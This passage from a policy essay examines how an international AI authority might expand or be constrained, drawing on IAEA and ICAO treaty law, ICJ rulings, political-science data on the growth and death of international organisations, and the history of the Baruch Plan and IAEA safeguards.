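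A treaty can give states a right to appeal an organisation's decisions, as the treaty behind ICAO, the civil aviation body, does. Qatar complained to ICAO's Council in 2017 after Bahrain, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates closed their airspace to its aircraft. The four states objected that the real dispute was about matters outside aviation. The Council rejected this objection by 23 votes to 4, with 6 abstentions, and the four states then appealed, according to the International Bar Association's *ICJ judgment on jurisdiction of the ICAO Council*.

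The states that challenged the ICAO Council's jurisdiction lost their appeal. The ICJ's *ICAO Council* (2020) held that a disagreement about aviation remains one even if it arises in a broader quarrel, and that the Council could consider issues outside aviation without harming its role as a judge of disputes. *Declaration of Judge Gevorgian* agreed with the result but objected to this "expansive view" of what the Council may address. The case is awkward for anyone who wants to rely on courts to contain an AI authority. The appeal prevented the Council from making the final decision about its own powers, but it also gave the Council a favourable judgment that its opponents will find hard to argue against.

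### Clauses that allow growth and clauses that block it

The IAEA's founding treaty, the Statute of 1956, is a good place to see which clauses matter.

Under its Statute, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) must seek to "accelerate and enlarge the contribution of atomic energy to peace, health and prosperity." That purpose could cover almost anything nuclear, but the Statute also lists the agency's functions and requires it to respect states' sovereign rights. Under the Statute itself, inspections apply only to projects the agency assists or where states ask for them.

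How far an organisation may go can depend as much on its treaty's definitions as on its stated purpose. The agency's Board of Governors may add to the list of "special fissionable material" by a simple majority. With only the quorum of 24 of the 35 governors present, and all of them voting, 13 votes would be enough. This power is small because the material has to be fissionable. The definition of "source material" is looser and ends with "such other material as the Board of Governors shall from time to time determine." A court would presumably stop the Board from adding a material with no nuclear use, such as wheat. It would find it much harder to set limits on a similar clause about dangerous AI, since people disagree about which systems are dangerous.

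An amendment to the Statute needs approval by two-thirds of the members voting in the General Conference and then acceptance by two-thirds of all members. It then binds all members, including those who voted against it. Congress prepared for this in 1957 with a law, now in the US Code as *Termination of authority and participation in Agency* (2018), that ends the government's authority to take part in the agency if the Senate formally refuses an amendment the members have adopted.

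Members have rarely used the amendment procedure. The IAEA's own edition of its *Statute* records three amendments up to the end of 1989, the first concerning seats on the Board. Requiring unanimity would make it harder to expand the organisation's powers, but it would also let a single member prevent the others from taking a power back. Some treaties have a middle rule, under which an amendment that creates new obligations binds only the members that accept it.

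**Binding decisions.** If a state breaks the rules of a project, the Board can call on it to fix the violation and report it to the other members and the UN. If the state does not comply, the Board can cut off assistance, ask for materials back, and recommend that the General Conference suspend the state's privileges. The Board cannot fine a company or close a reactor that the agency did not help build. The IAEA Statute also forbids the agency to attach political, economic or military conditions to its assistance if they are incompatible with the Statute. An AI authority that supplied models or compute should be bound by a similar rule, unlike the owner of the desert well.

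**Dispute settlement.** If members cannot settle a dispute about the IAEA Statute by negotiation, it goes to the International Court of Justice unless they agree on another method. This keeps the agency from being the final judge of its own powers, but only if a member is willing to bring a case. If a treaty gave the last word to an AI authority's own board, the authority would meet the test of final say as soon as the treaty took effect.

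**Withdrawal.** A member can leave the IAEA by sending a letter. During the Statute's first five years, a member could leave only if it was unwilling to accept an amendment. A member that leaves must still pay its contribution for the year and honour its project contracts.

The IAEA Statute has no expiry date. It only required members to consider, at their fifth annual conference, whether to hold a general review. An expiry date is a stronger limit than a review because it shifts the burden of winning a vote from those who want change to those who want the body to continue. It still guarantees little. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty originally ran for 25 years, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely.

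### A worked example: "prevent dangerous AI"

A treaty's main clause might read, "The Agency shall prevent the development and use of dangerous AI." If the treaty did not define "dangerous AI" or list the agency's powers, the agency's lawyers could extend it as follows.

1. Chips. Developers need large numbers of advanced chips to train a dangerous model, and the agency can't prevent what it can't see. It must therefore keep a register of chips and approve large sales.
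2. Data centres. The register is useless if owners can lie, so the agency must be able to inspect. A training run might finish while diplomats were still exchanging letters, so it must also be able to order a shutdown.
3. Research publications. A paper on cheaper training methods could let someone build a dangerous model with too few chips to appear on the register. The agency must therefore read such papers before they come out, and stop some of them.
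4. Staff. Researchers carry the same methods in their heads. The agency must know who they are, question them, and perhaps keep them from joining laboratories that it does not supervise.

The lawyers would have precedents for the last step. The IAEA's inspectors may have access to anyone whose job involves safeguarded materials. In 1926 the interwar court said that the International Labour Organization, which protects workers, could propose rules that also covered the same work when the employer did it himself, if this was incidental to protecting the workers. As Gadkowski summarises the judges' reasoning, states that wanted a limit would have written one into the treaty.

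A government could object, with good reason, that in 1949 the judges let the UN enforce obligations its members had already accepted, while this agency would create new ones for states, companies and private citizens. It could also cite the *Lotus* case of 1927, in which the interwar court held that restrictions on the independence of states cannot be presumed. A cautious court might therefore allow the register and refuse the shutdown orders. But the government would be relying on the judges to be cautious, and it might never get the case before them.

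A safer clause would read: "The Agency shall verify that states report every training run above the amount of compute stated in this treaty. It has no powers other than those listed here." The list could then address each step separately, and the principle of speciality would support the list.

| Step | Narrower wording | Argument from speciality |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Owners report large clusters; the agency has no say over sales | Verifying reports does not require control of trade |
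| Data centres | Inspectors measure compute at agreed sites; only governments may order a shutdown | The agency can report a violation without being able to stop it |
| Research publications | The agency may not review or restrict them | The amount of compute used is the same whatever anyone publishes |
| Staff | Inspectors may question site operators about the equipment only | Where researchers work does not change the measurement |

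Most of the difference comes from replacing "prevent" with "verify." Almost anything could help prevent dangerous AI, but an agency can measure compute without controlling what people write or where they work. The arguments in the last column resemble the one that defeated the WHO, which was that its work would have been the same whether or not nuclear weapons were legal.

Under the narrow clause, a fixed limit misses more of the dangerous models as training gets cheaper. Members will then want the agency's board to lower the limit, and if the board may do so without restriction, it can widen the agency's reach by a vote. The treaty could set a minimum and require a formal amendment to go below it, but some dangerous systems might then fall outside the agency's reach.

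### Growth that leaves the text alone

The way members apply a treaty can change what it means. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969, anyone interpreting a treaty must take into account later practice that shows the members' agreement about its meaning. In 1996 the ICJ looked for such a practice at the WHO and found none. The resolution in which the WHO asked about nuclear weapons could not by itself count as such a practice, particularly since some members had opposed it. A government that dislikes something an AI agency has started to do should therefore object early and in writing. If the agency reviewed research papers for ten years without a complaint, its lawyers would have a much better case that the treaty allowed this than they had in the first year.

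The agency's power could also grow in ways that give a court nothing to interpret. Banks might refuse to lend to companies that ignore the agency's voluntary guidance. Governments might dismiss their own AI testers because the agency's are better, and after a few years be unable to check its work. Neither change would break the treaty. The exit clause would still be legally sound, even for a country that could no longer do without the agency's models.

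A treaty can also make an organisation look stronger than it is. Article 43 of the UN Charter provides for agreements under which members would make armed forces available to the Security Council. No member has ever concluded such an agreement, so the Council does not have the troops at its call that the text suggests.

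## Political science: predictions of growth and counts of what organisations did

Courts decide whether an organisation is allowed to take on a new task. Political scientists have argued since the 1940s about whether its staff and members will want it to, and they now have datasets large enough to test some of their predictions.

### Six predictions

David Mitrany, a Romanian-born British scholar, made the classic case for international bodies limited to one function in *A Working Peace System* (1943). He distrusted plans for a world federation and thought governments should instead set up a separate agency for each practical problem, such as railways, shipping or disease, with whatever members and powers the problem required. Political scientists call this functionalism. Mitrany argued that an agency's authority stays limited to its task because people obey a railway board, for example,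 only in order to have trains. But he also refused to fix an agency's powers in advance, since he expected the powers it needed to become clear through its work. This is less reassuring for AI than for railways, because the work might require very large powers.

In the 1950s, the American political scientist Ernst Haas started from Mitrany's ideas but used European integration as his model and reached a different conclusion. His theory, neofunctionalism, holds that integration in one field creates pressure for integration in others, which he called spillover. Some of the pressure is technical. A common market in steel works badly if each country's railways charge more to carry foreign steel, so somebody proposes common rules for railways. The rest is political, because companies and unions start to lobby the new centre instead of their own capitals, and its officials encourage them. By the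 1970s, Haas had lost much of his confidence in the theory, after European governments had been less willing to hand over powers than he expected.

*Delegation and Agency in International Organizations* (Hawkins, Lake and colleagues, 2006) borrows an approach from economics, treating states as principals who hire an organisation as their agent. The agent knows more about its work than the states do and can use this to shirk or to pursue its own aims, behaviour that economists call slack. The states can respond by demanding reports, cutting the budget, replacing the director or rewriting the contract. Most of these responses require the states to agree, so when they are quarrelling the agent has more freedom than one would expect from the treaty.

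Michael Barnett and Martha Finnemore, in *Rules for the World* (2004), think this underrates what bureaucrats can do without disobeying anyone. Officials define the problem, and governments accept the definition because the officials are the experts. When the International Monetary Fund's advice failed to fix a country's finances, its staff tended to conclude that they had to involve themselves in more of the country's economy, so failure expanded the Fund's role. An AI inspectorate that missed a dangerous model could likewise argue that it needed more access, and it might be right.

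Alexander Wendt argued in 2003 that a world state, which he defines by its monopoly on organised violence, is inevitable, perhaps within a century or two. In his account, war becomes more destructive as technology improves, which pushes states to control force jointly. People and states that others treat as inferior also keep struggling for recognition, and no arrangement is stable until all of them have it. Wendt thinks only a world state can guarantee that recognition.

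Daniel Deudney agrees with Wendt that modern weapons make anarchy intolerable, but in *Bounding Power* (2007) he treats a world government that holds all the weapons as an equal danger. His remedy is for states to restrain one another without a central ruler. He uses the early United States as an example, because its member states kept their militias and the federal government had only a small army.

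These theories lead to different expectations about an AI authority twenty years after its founding.

| Theory | What observers would see if it is right | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Mitrany's functionalism | Powers change only when the technical work does | The authority uses its control of chips to settle an unrelated quarrel |
| Haas's neofunctionalism | AI companies lobby for uniform rules, and members add cloud computing, data and hiring to the mandate | Members put up with the friction between AI rules and everything else |
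| Principal–agent theory | Staff overstep, and members cut the budget or replace the director | Members agree that staff have overstepped and still cannot stop them |
| Barnett and Finnemore on bureaucracy | Staff widen the definition of "dangerous AI", and each failure ends in a request for more access | Staff narrow the definition or give up a task without pressure |
| Wendt's world state | Members put the force behind AI rules under joint command, and excluded states fight for an equal voice | Great powers keep separate forces for centuries and weaker states accept it |
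| Deudney's mutual restraint | Members inspect one another and keep the means to resist the authority | Mutual inspection fails and members hand enforcement to a single centre |

Wendt's prediction is nearly impossible to test on any useful timescale, because he can treat every setback as a delay. The record of past organisations is mainly evidence about whether narrow bodies broaden, who controls them, and whether members can shut them down or leave.

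### Do narrow organisations stay narrow?

Hooghe, Lenz and Marks (2019), in *A Theory of International Organization*, followed 76 organisations from 1950 to 2010. They used eight legal, financial and organisational indicators to count how many of 25 policy fields each organisation was responsible for in each year. They also sorted the organisations by the wording of their founding documents. They classed 32 as general-purpose because their aims were open-ended, like the European Union's "ever closer union", and the other 44 as task-specific because their treaties spelled out their purpose fairly completely.

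Between their founding and 2010, the general-purpose organisations took on 6.2 additional policy fields on average, while the task-specific ones took on about one. That is roughly one new field every five years for a general-purpose organisation and one every 45 years for a task-specific one.

This is the best evidence that a narrow AI authority would stay narrow. It is also hard to reconcile with a simple version of Haas's theory, in which integration spreads from any starting point, because spillover happened mostly in organisations whose founders had allowed for it.

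An average of one field could include a few bodies that grew a great deal, and those exceptions matter to a person worried about a world state. The coding may also miss some growth. Hooghe and colleagues reclassified the founding documents each year, so an organisation that rewrote its purpose in open-ended terms could move to the general-purpose group, and its later growth would then count there. The scale of 25 fields is also coarse. If an AI authority moved from checking training runs to approving the models used in hospitals, banks and schools, one coder might record several new fields and another might put it all under technology.

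The main difficulty is that Hooghe and colleagues expect a task-specific organisation to broaden its range only if the problem it deals with spreads into new areas. The task-specific bodies they studied regulate whaling or do research in particle physics. AI, unlike whaling, has already spread into areas such as banking. Their theory therefore leaves open whether an AI authority would behave like these bodies, even if its treaty were equally precise.

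They also explain why states write such different treaties. An open-ended commitment is risky because a member cannot know what the others will later ask of it, so states make one only with peoples whose norms they largely share. When states must work with everyone affected by a problem, they protect themselves by specifying the task. The median general-purpose organisation has 10 members, compared with 110 for the median task-specific one.

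If this holds for AI, the United States, China and a hundred other countries are unlikely to sign a treaty as vague as "prevent dangerous AI." But a few friendly democracies that founded a joint laboratory could trust one another enough to leave its purpose open, and it would then be the type of organisation that grows. On this evidence, a small group is more of a concern than an organisation that every country joins, though worries about a world state usually focus on universal membership.

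The pattern has exceptions, such as the UN. Nearly every country is a member, and Hooghe and colleagues describe its range of policies as almost as diverse as a national state's. So a worldwide organisation can have a very broad agenda, although the UN lacks control over most of the issues on its agenda.

### Who holds the power inside the organisation

The number of policy fields is relevant only to the first of the six tests. Hooghe and colleagues also measured two things closer to the second test, whether an organisation has the final say over its own powers. These were delegation, in which states hand decisions to an organisation's staff or court, and pooling, in which states decide jointly without a national veto. They looked at six kinds of decision: making policy, changing the constitution, setting the budget, enforcing financial obligations, admitting members and suspending them.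 For each, they recorded who sets the agenda, who takes the final decision, whether it binds members, and whether members must ratify it first. They also coded how the organisation settles disputes. The IAEA's amendment rule is an example of pooling, because two-thirds of its members can amend the Statute for all of them.

Delegation and pooling have different causes. States delegate more as an organisation covers more policy areas, because somebody has to prepare the agenda and settle disputes. They pool more when they expect many members, because each additional veto makes a decision harder to reach. Members of a worldwide AI authority with one task would therefore have little reason to delegate but strong reason to let majorities bind the rest. Its staff might remain weak while a government that lost a vote had to accept limits on its own AI industry.

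Nationalism works against both. Hooghe and colleagues find that governments resist giving an organisation more authority once it becomes a divisive issue at home, even if more authority would help the organisation do its work. AI is already a divisive issue, as Donald Trump's speech to the General Assembly in September 2026 showed. Technical bodies usually avoid this resistance because few voters have heard of them.

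A second group of researchers built the *International Authority Database*, which records what 34 organisations had the power to do between 1920 and 2013. In most of these, states remain largely in control. The organisations have the most authority when they set agendas and settle disputes between states, and relatively little when they monitor members or enforce decisions. An AI authority would need to be strong at monitoring, and perhaps at enforcement, to do anything useful, so it would be unusual from the start, even before any drift.

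### Which organisations die

If members can close an organisation, they have a more important check on it than any clause about its powers. Estimates of how often they do so depend on what counts as closing.

Eilstrup-Sangiovanni (2018), in *Death of international organizations*, listed 561 organisations that states founded between 1815 and 2005. By 2015, 218 of them, or 39 percent, had ceased to exist. These had lasted 23 years on average, and about half had ended within two decades. Gray (2026), in *Operationalizing Institutional Vitality*, nevertheless writes that organisations very rarely die outright.

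Much of the gap comes from the word "outright," which excludes successions and mergers. Among Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's 218 dead organisations, 61 had a successor and 40 merged with another organisation or were absorbed by one. Members dissolved 58. Another 48 lapsed through inactivity, and four ended because their treaties expired. Without the successions and mergers, there were 110 known deaths, about a fifth of all the organisations on the list.

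Even that figure may be too high for major organisations. *Governance abhors a vacuum* (Dijkstra, Debre and Heinkelmann-Wild, 2023) traced what happened to 26 of them after they closed. Other institutions fully replaced nine and took over some of the functions or assets of another twelve, so only five disappeared completely. The League of Nations left its Geneva headquarters to the UN, and many of its officials helped design the institutions that followed. If governments dissolved an AI authority, its chip register and inspectors might well pass to another organisation, perhaps one with a broader mandate.

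Narrow organisations died more often than broad ones in Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's data, probably because they had nothing else to do when their task lost its importance. Security organisations also died more often than average, while technical and scientific organisations and those with worldwide membership lasted longer. An AI authority would have a narrow mandate, deal with both security and technical matters, and have worldwide membership, so these averages don't clearly predict how long it would last.

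The European Commission of the Danube, whose powers the world court interpreted in 1927, had its own ships, police and courts. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni describes its authority as approaching that of a sovereign state. It managed one river for more than 70 years and ended after the balance of power in eastern Europe shifted. A body with a narrow mandate can therefore have means of coercion for decades without becoming a general government. But the commission could not make the surrounding states' armies useless by closing the river.

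Debre and Dijkstra (2020), in *Institutional design for a post-liberal order*, asked which features help an organisation survive. They sampled 150 organisations from 1815 to 2014 and distinguished those that died from those that were replaced or integrated into another body. Secretariat size was the only significant predictor of death, and organisations with larger secretariats were more likely to survive. Once Debre and Dijkstra accounted for an organisation's design, wars between members, economic crises and domestic politics had no significant effect.

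Barnett and Finnemore would expect this, since a large staff has the skills and the motive to defend its jobs. But Debre and Dijkstra concede that powerful states may instead invest in the organisations they want to keep, in which case a large secretariat would be a sign of support and not the cause of survival. The members of an AI authority with a thousand inspectors could not easily get rid of it if the first explanation is right, and would not want to if the second is.

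Debre and Dijkstra expected organisations with easy amendment, withdrawal clauses or loosely worded mandates to survive longer because they could adapt. They found no effect. Negotiators of an AI treaty would still have good reasons to argue over these clauses, which affect what the authority may do and who stays in it, but they should not count on the clauses to determine whether the authority lasts.

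### The living, the idle and the changed

An organisation can also survive without doing much. Gray (2018), in *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, studied 70 economic organisations meant to promote free trade among their members. She estimated how much each organisation's members should trade, given the size of their economies, the distance between them and whether they shared a language, a border or a colonial past. She classed an organisation as a zombie if it still held meetings but its members traded less than the estimate. About 52 percent of the organisations in her data were alive, 38 percent were zombies and 10 percent were dead.

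More than a third of the organisations Gray studied were zombies, which had offices and staff but could not manage even their first task. This counts against the assumption that bureaucracies naturally expand. Gray found that organisations did better when their secretariats had autonomy and were in places where talented people wanted to live. The Caribbean Community, for instance, had trouble filling senior posts in Georgetown, Guyana, after the city became poorer and more violent. An AI authority would have to hire from the same small pool as the AI companies, which can pay far more than an international agency. It may be more likely to become idle than despotic, though an idle authority would do little to reassure people who fear dangerous AI.

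Gray judges organisations by their original purpose, so her measure can miss growth into new areas. The Economic Community of West African States did little for trade after 1975. In 1990 it turned to security and intervened in Liberia's civil war, and it now has what many observers consider the most effective peacekeeping system in Africa. Judged on trade alone, it could look like a failure, but it gained a new subject and, with its members' consent, soldiers, both of which count under the six tests.

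Organisations that have lost their purpose seem especially likely to look for a new one. Gray's 2026 brief describes two such searches, one led by an organisation's president and the other by member governments. The Marshall Plan, the American aid programme for postwar Europe, took over much of the World Bank's original job of reconstruction. In the 1960s the bank's president, George Woods, turned it towards economic development and put research at the centre of its lending. After the Marshall Plan's money ran out, the member governments of the European organisation that had coordinated the aid kept meeting but achieved little. In 1961 they replaced it with the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, which had a wider range of work.

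The World Bank's history fits Barnett and Finnemore's account, and the OECD's fits principal–agent theory. Neither organisation escaped its members' control. An AI authority is also unlikely to run out of work, so it would have one less reason to seek new tasks. It might start looking for them if its treaty covered only today's training methods, because a change in technology could leave hundreds of experts with nothing to inspect.

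### Leaving

The fifth of the six tests is exit. Inken von Borzyskowski and Felicity Vabulas, who have collected the main data on it, counted about 200 withdrawals from 493 organisations between 1945 and the mid-2010s, which is few for so many organisations over seven decades. The World Tourism Organization and the International Whaling Commission lost members most often, and no state has permanently left the UN.

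If few members leave an organisation, it may be because they are content, because leaving would do them too much harm, or because ignoring the organisation is easier. Rich democracies such as Canada, France and the United States are among the states that leave most often. Perhaps their voters care more about sovereignty, but these countries can also withstand the consequences of leaving.

The United States has recently added to the count. Good Authority, a site where political scientists write about current events, reported on Trump's plans to withdraw from dozens of organisations. In January 2026 the White House published a list of 66, including the UN climate convention. American withdrawal from the World Health Organization took effect the same month, and the WHO had already begun to cut its budget and staff. Principal–agent theorists expect a dissatisfied principal to behave this way,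 except that the United States acted alone.

A powerful member's departure need not destroy an organisation. Borzyskowski and Vabulas conclude in *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?* that some kinds of withdrawal can hasten an organisation's end. They also conclude that when a regional hegemon leaves, the remaining members may reform the organisation or make it more resilient, and countries may later return. An AI authority could therefore survive an American exit, at least formally. Whether it could still control anything would depend on where the chips and the best models were.

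These withdrawals show that the most powerful state can leave organisations that have little power over it. They provide almost no evidence about whether a small country could leave an AI authority whose models it depends on, because few of the organisations could have switched off anything the departing state needed.

### The cases missing from the data

Counts of formal powers rely on written rules, which can overstate or understate an organisation's power in practice. The World Trade Organization's treaty allows votes, but its members almost always decide by consensus, so the rules overstate how easily a majority can bind a minority. Rules can also understate influence, as they did with the IAEA's early safety standards. An AI body could likewise have a delegation score near zero and still be influential because every government had come to trust its tests.

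Datasets of international organisations cannot include the strong ones that states refused to create, such as the atomic authority that the United States proposed in 1946. This may be reassuring, since states seem to reject bodies that might dominate them. But it also means that the mild record of existing organisations comes from those that states considered safe enough to join. If fear of catastrophe persuaded governments to accept a much stronger AI authority, that record would be a poor guide to what happened next.

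Hooghe and colleagues also warn that, seen over a long stretch of history, their record is a single case, the American-led order after the Second World War. Their updated dataset, *International authority* (2023), ends in 2019 for delegation and pooling and in 2017 for policy range, before the recent American withdrawals. In *The Institutional Dynamics of Global Governance in Hard Times*, Faude and Karlsrud (2025) point to shifts in power between states and the rise of nationalism as sources of strain since then. Those forces probably make growth by treaty harder, but they would do less to stop a body whose power grew because AI became more powerful.

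No organisation in these datasets has controlled a technology like AI. The Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC) deals with something the whole economy uses, but its members own the oil and it only coordinates how much they produce. Central banks and electricity networks might be better comparisons, but most are national.

None of the 561 organisations on Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's list became a world state. If an AI authority were a typical member of that group and the cases were independent, a rough calculation would put its chance of becoming one below about 0.5 percent, with 95 percent confidence. If only ten of the organisations resembled an AI authority closely enough to count, the upper limit would rise to about 26 percent, and if none did, there would be no limit. The estimate therefore depends almost entirely on which organisations resemble an AI authority, and their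 histories are a better guide to that than their number.

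## Case history: nuclear control from the Baruch Plan to the IAEA

The atomic authority that the United States proposed in 1946 never existed, but its designers left detailed plans for a body with a narrow mandate that was much stronger than any such body states have accepted since. In 1957, governments set up the IAEA, a weak body for the same technology. The two bodies are the closest precedents for a strong and a weak AI authority.

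### The authority that nobody built

In January 1946 the US secretary of state asked a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, to work out how the world might control atomic energy. Five consultants did most of the work, among them J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb. They gave their answer in March in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), usually called *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* after Acheson and the consultants' chairman, David Lilienthal.

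If nations may mine uranium and run large reactors for peaceful purposes, inspectors have to judge whether a lawful activity hides an unlawful purpose. The consultants thought no inspectorate could do this reliably while nations were rivals, so they proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would do all the dangerous work itself. Anyone else's uranium mine would then be a danger signal, whatever its owner intended, and inspectors could notice a forbidden mine much more easily than a hidden purpose.

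The Authority would own or lease the world's useful deposits of uranium and thorium, run the mines and refineries, and build and operate every plant that could make material for bombs. It would also research atomic explosives, so that it would be the first to know if another material turned out to be dangerous. States and private groups could do the safer work under licence. A government that wanted a research reactor would submit the design for approval and lease fuel that the Authority had "denatured" to make it hard to use in a bomb.

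The consultants looked for ways to limit this power. In *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* they wrote that the Authority should keep only the activities that security required, since too much centralisation might "make the price of security seem too high." The Authority's reactors would produce electricity as a by-product, which it would hand over at the power station, and each country would decide who got it. A UN organ, perhaps the Security Council, would oversee the Authority much as congressional committees oversee American agencies.

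The consultants also planned for the Authority's collapse. It would spread its plants and stockpiles among the nations and protect them with a token guard at most. If a country seized the plants on its soil, its rivals would have similar plants on theirs, and the consultants estimated that the country would need a year or more to make enough bombs to affect a war. This is a serious answer to Kant's worry about a government without rivals, because the members would keep the physical means of stopping the Authority.

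The plan was weaker on the test of who has the final say. The consultants expected new discoveries to move the line between dangerous and safe activities, but they did not settle whether the member nations, a UN organ or the Authority itself would redraw it. Since the Authority was supposed to know more than anyone else about atomic energy, its staff would have been hard to contradict.

### Baruch's penalties and the Soviet reply

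President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the American proposal to the UN Atomic Energy Commission. Baruch thought a system that only gave warning was not enough. In his speech of 14 June, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he kept most of the consultants' design and added "immediate, swift, and sure punishment." Punishable offences included possessing a bomb, seizing one of the Authority's plants and running a dangerous project without a licence. No country could use its Security Council veto to protect itself from punishment. Baruch also suggested that the UN could punish individuals, as the Allies were then doing at Nuremberg. He wanted national atomic agencies to be subordinate to the Authority where its work required it.

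Baruch said that he objected to the veto only on this matter. But he also said that a country giving up its best weapon would need a guarantee against biological weapons and gas, and perhaps against war itself. He added that a man who learns to say "A" can learn the rest of the alphabet. Baruch was hoping for spillover more than a decade before Haas wrote about it.

Some of the people involved liked the plan because they saw it as a form of world government. In an article for *The New York Times Magazine*, quoted by Common Dreams, Oppenheimer wrote that the plan proposed "that in the field of atomic energy there be set up a world government." According to Global Governance Forum, he wanted the Authority to have sovereign powers only over atomic energy, but expected that states could extend such a commitment to other fields. He also thought the Authority would need useful peaceful work to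 flourish. He doubted that the United States would have had a federal government if the tasks that individual American states could not handle had meant little to ordinary people.

Acheson told Baruch's team that world government did not mean a "damned thing," because a government stops working when a fifth of the people will not go along with it.

The Soviet Union opposed the plan. Its delegate, Andrei Gromyko, explained why in a March 1947 speech to the Security Council, reported in the Wanganui Chronicle's *Russia Wants Atomic Bombs All Destroyed* (1947). He wanted the existing bombs destroyed before anyone signed a treaty, whereas Baruch had offered to give them up only once a system of control was working. He said the Soviet Union could not count on the goodwill of the majority it would always face in the control body, and would not let that majority decide the fate of its economy. He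 also wanted only the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto, to punish violators.

These objections may have been partly a pretext. The University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* notes that Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, followed the talks closely but did not necessarily believe an agreement was possible or even desirable. The Soviet Union was working on its own bomb, which it tested in 1949. Still, any country that expects to lose most votes has the same reason to refuse, and today either the United States or China could raise nearly the same objections as Gromyko to an AI authority.

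The UN commission adopted the Baruch Plan by ten votes to none in December 1946, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, according to Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, conclude from this period that radical schemes for control can win broad support, but that the support may be tenuous and cynical. The same may be true of support for an AI institution, even if many people sign a call for one.

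### What states accepted instead

In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed an agency to spread the peaceful use of atomic energy, and the IAEA's Statute came into force in 1957. The agency owned no mines and ran no power plants. The Statute limited its checks on nuclear material, known as safeguards, to projects it assisted, unless a state asked for more.

Most of the agency's present power rests on that exception, because later treaties obliged states to ask.

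| Step | Power added | What set it off | Did states have to consent again? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute, 1957 | Checks on projects the agency assists, or at a state's request | Eisenhower's proposal | Founding consent |
| Comprehensive safeguards agreements, from the early 1970s | Checks on all nuclear material in a country | The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 | Yes, one agreement for each state |
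| Stronger use of those agreements, 1992–95 | Environmental samples, and a reaffirmed right to ask for special inspections at undeclared sites | Iraq's secret programme | No, the Board relied on existing agreements |
| Additional Protocol, 1997 | More reporting and access to more places at short notice | Iraq, and suspicions about North Korea | Yes, state by state |
| State-wide assessment, from the 2000s | Staff judge a country as a whole and plan inspections accordingly | More information than site-by-site checks could use | No new treaty |
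| Revised rules for states with little nuclear material, 2005 | Fewer exemptions from reporting and inspection | Concern that the exemptions hid too much | Yes, by an exchange of letters |

The discovery in Iraq did the most to change the system. Iraq had accepted comprehensive safeguards, and inspectors regularly visited its research centre at Tuwaitha. After the Gulf War of 1991, the Security Council sent IAEA teams to search the country, and they found a large secret programme to enrich uranium (raise the share of the isotope that can fuel a bomb). Earlier inspections had missed it because they checked what Iraq declared, and Iraq had not declared the programme. Some of the work took place at Tuwaitha itself, in buildings the inspectors were not entitled to enter.

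In Iraq the agency briefly had something like the power that Baruch wanted. The Security Council's ceasefire terms let it search where it liked, take custody of material usable in weapons, and destroy equipment. But these powers came from the Council and from Iraq's defeat, and no other member had to accept anything like them.

For other states, the agency's lawyers and Board divided the proposed reforms into those that existing agreements allowed and those that needed new consent. The first group included taking environmental samples at places inspectors already visited. The second included routine visits to other places, and it became the Additional Protocol. A state that accepts the protocol reports on matters such as uranium mining and the manufacture of enrichment equipment. It also gives inspectors access to a location within 24 hours, and sometimes within two hours, according to World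 Nuclear News' *IAEA reports on verification activities in 2018*.

The protocol can help inspectors find things they would otherwise miss. In 2019 and 2020 they used it to gain access to three undeclared places in Iran and found man-made uranium particles at each, as the IAEA later told its Board. But Iran had never ratified the protocol. It had been applying the protocol voluntarily under the 2015 nuclear deal, and stopped doing so in February 2021.

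Many states have never accepted the Additional Protocol. At the end of 2024, 137 of the 182 states with comprehensive agreements had a protocol in force, according to agency figures in Energy Jobline's *IAEA Applied Safeguards for 190 States* (2025). For 75 of those 137, the agency concluded that all nuclear material was in peaceful use. For 61 others, it could conclude this only about the material they had declared. In 2026, nearly thirty years after the Board approved the text, the EU was still encouraging the remaining states to join.

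The revised rules for states with little nuclear material have met similar resistance. The IAEA cannot impose them on states that keep the old version. It has instead stopped drawing a safeguards conclusion for those states, a step that a government may find embarrassing but can tolerate.

State-wide assessment is the best example of growth by practice. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, explains how it works. Analysts compare what a state reports with what inspectors collect on site and with other information, such as news articles or tips from other governments. An internal database gathers published material twice a day, and analysts remove what is irrelevant. If a state's declared imports do not match its shipping records or an inspector's measurements, the IAEA looks for an explanation.

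From 2012, Russia and several other members complained that the agency's staff had changed the system without proper permission and might rely on intelligence from hostile governments. The staff wrote two long explanations and promised to stay within the existing agreements, but the members did not reverse the change, and the practice continued.

Over these steps, the IAEA's staff became able to do much more with the information they had, but they generally needed a state to sign an agreement before they could enter a new kind of place. This limit has held for decades, but it would be weaker for an AI agency because a single data centre can contain far more information than a uranium store.

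The agency's inspection work has hardly grown since 2018. It carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications in 191 states in 2025, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026), compared with 3,011 in 2018. It also maintained nearly 1,400 cameras, bought more than 2,800 satellite images and checked more than 24,000 seals, which show whether anyone has opened a container. It has employed about 2,500 people in recent years, many of whom work on medicine, farming or reactor safety rather than inspections.

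The IAEA has a growing funding problem. The United States and China together owe 45 percent of its annual budget, and both have increasingly paid late. Pearls and Irritations' *Funding crisis leaves UN nuclear watchdog begging for resources* (2026) puts their share at roughly $250 million, which implies a total budget of around $550 million. In June the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, warned that it could not meet its legal obligations without significant payments soon. Two members can therefore bring the agency close to a standstill without a vote, simply by paying late.

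### Where coercion stops

When the IAEA's Board finds that a state has broken its safeguards agreement, it reports the state to the Security Council. The Council then decides how to respond, and any of its five permanent members can veto action.

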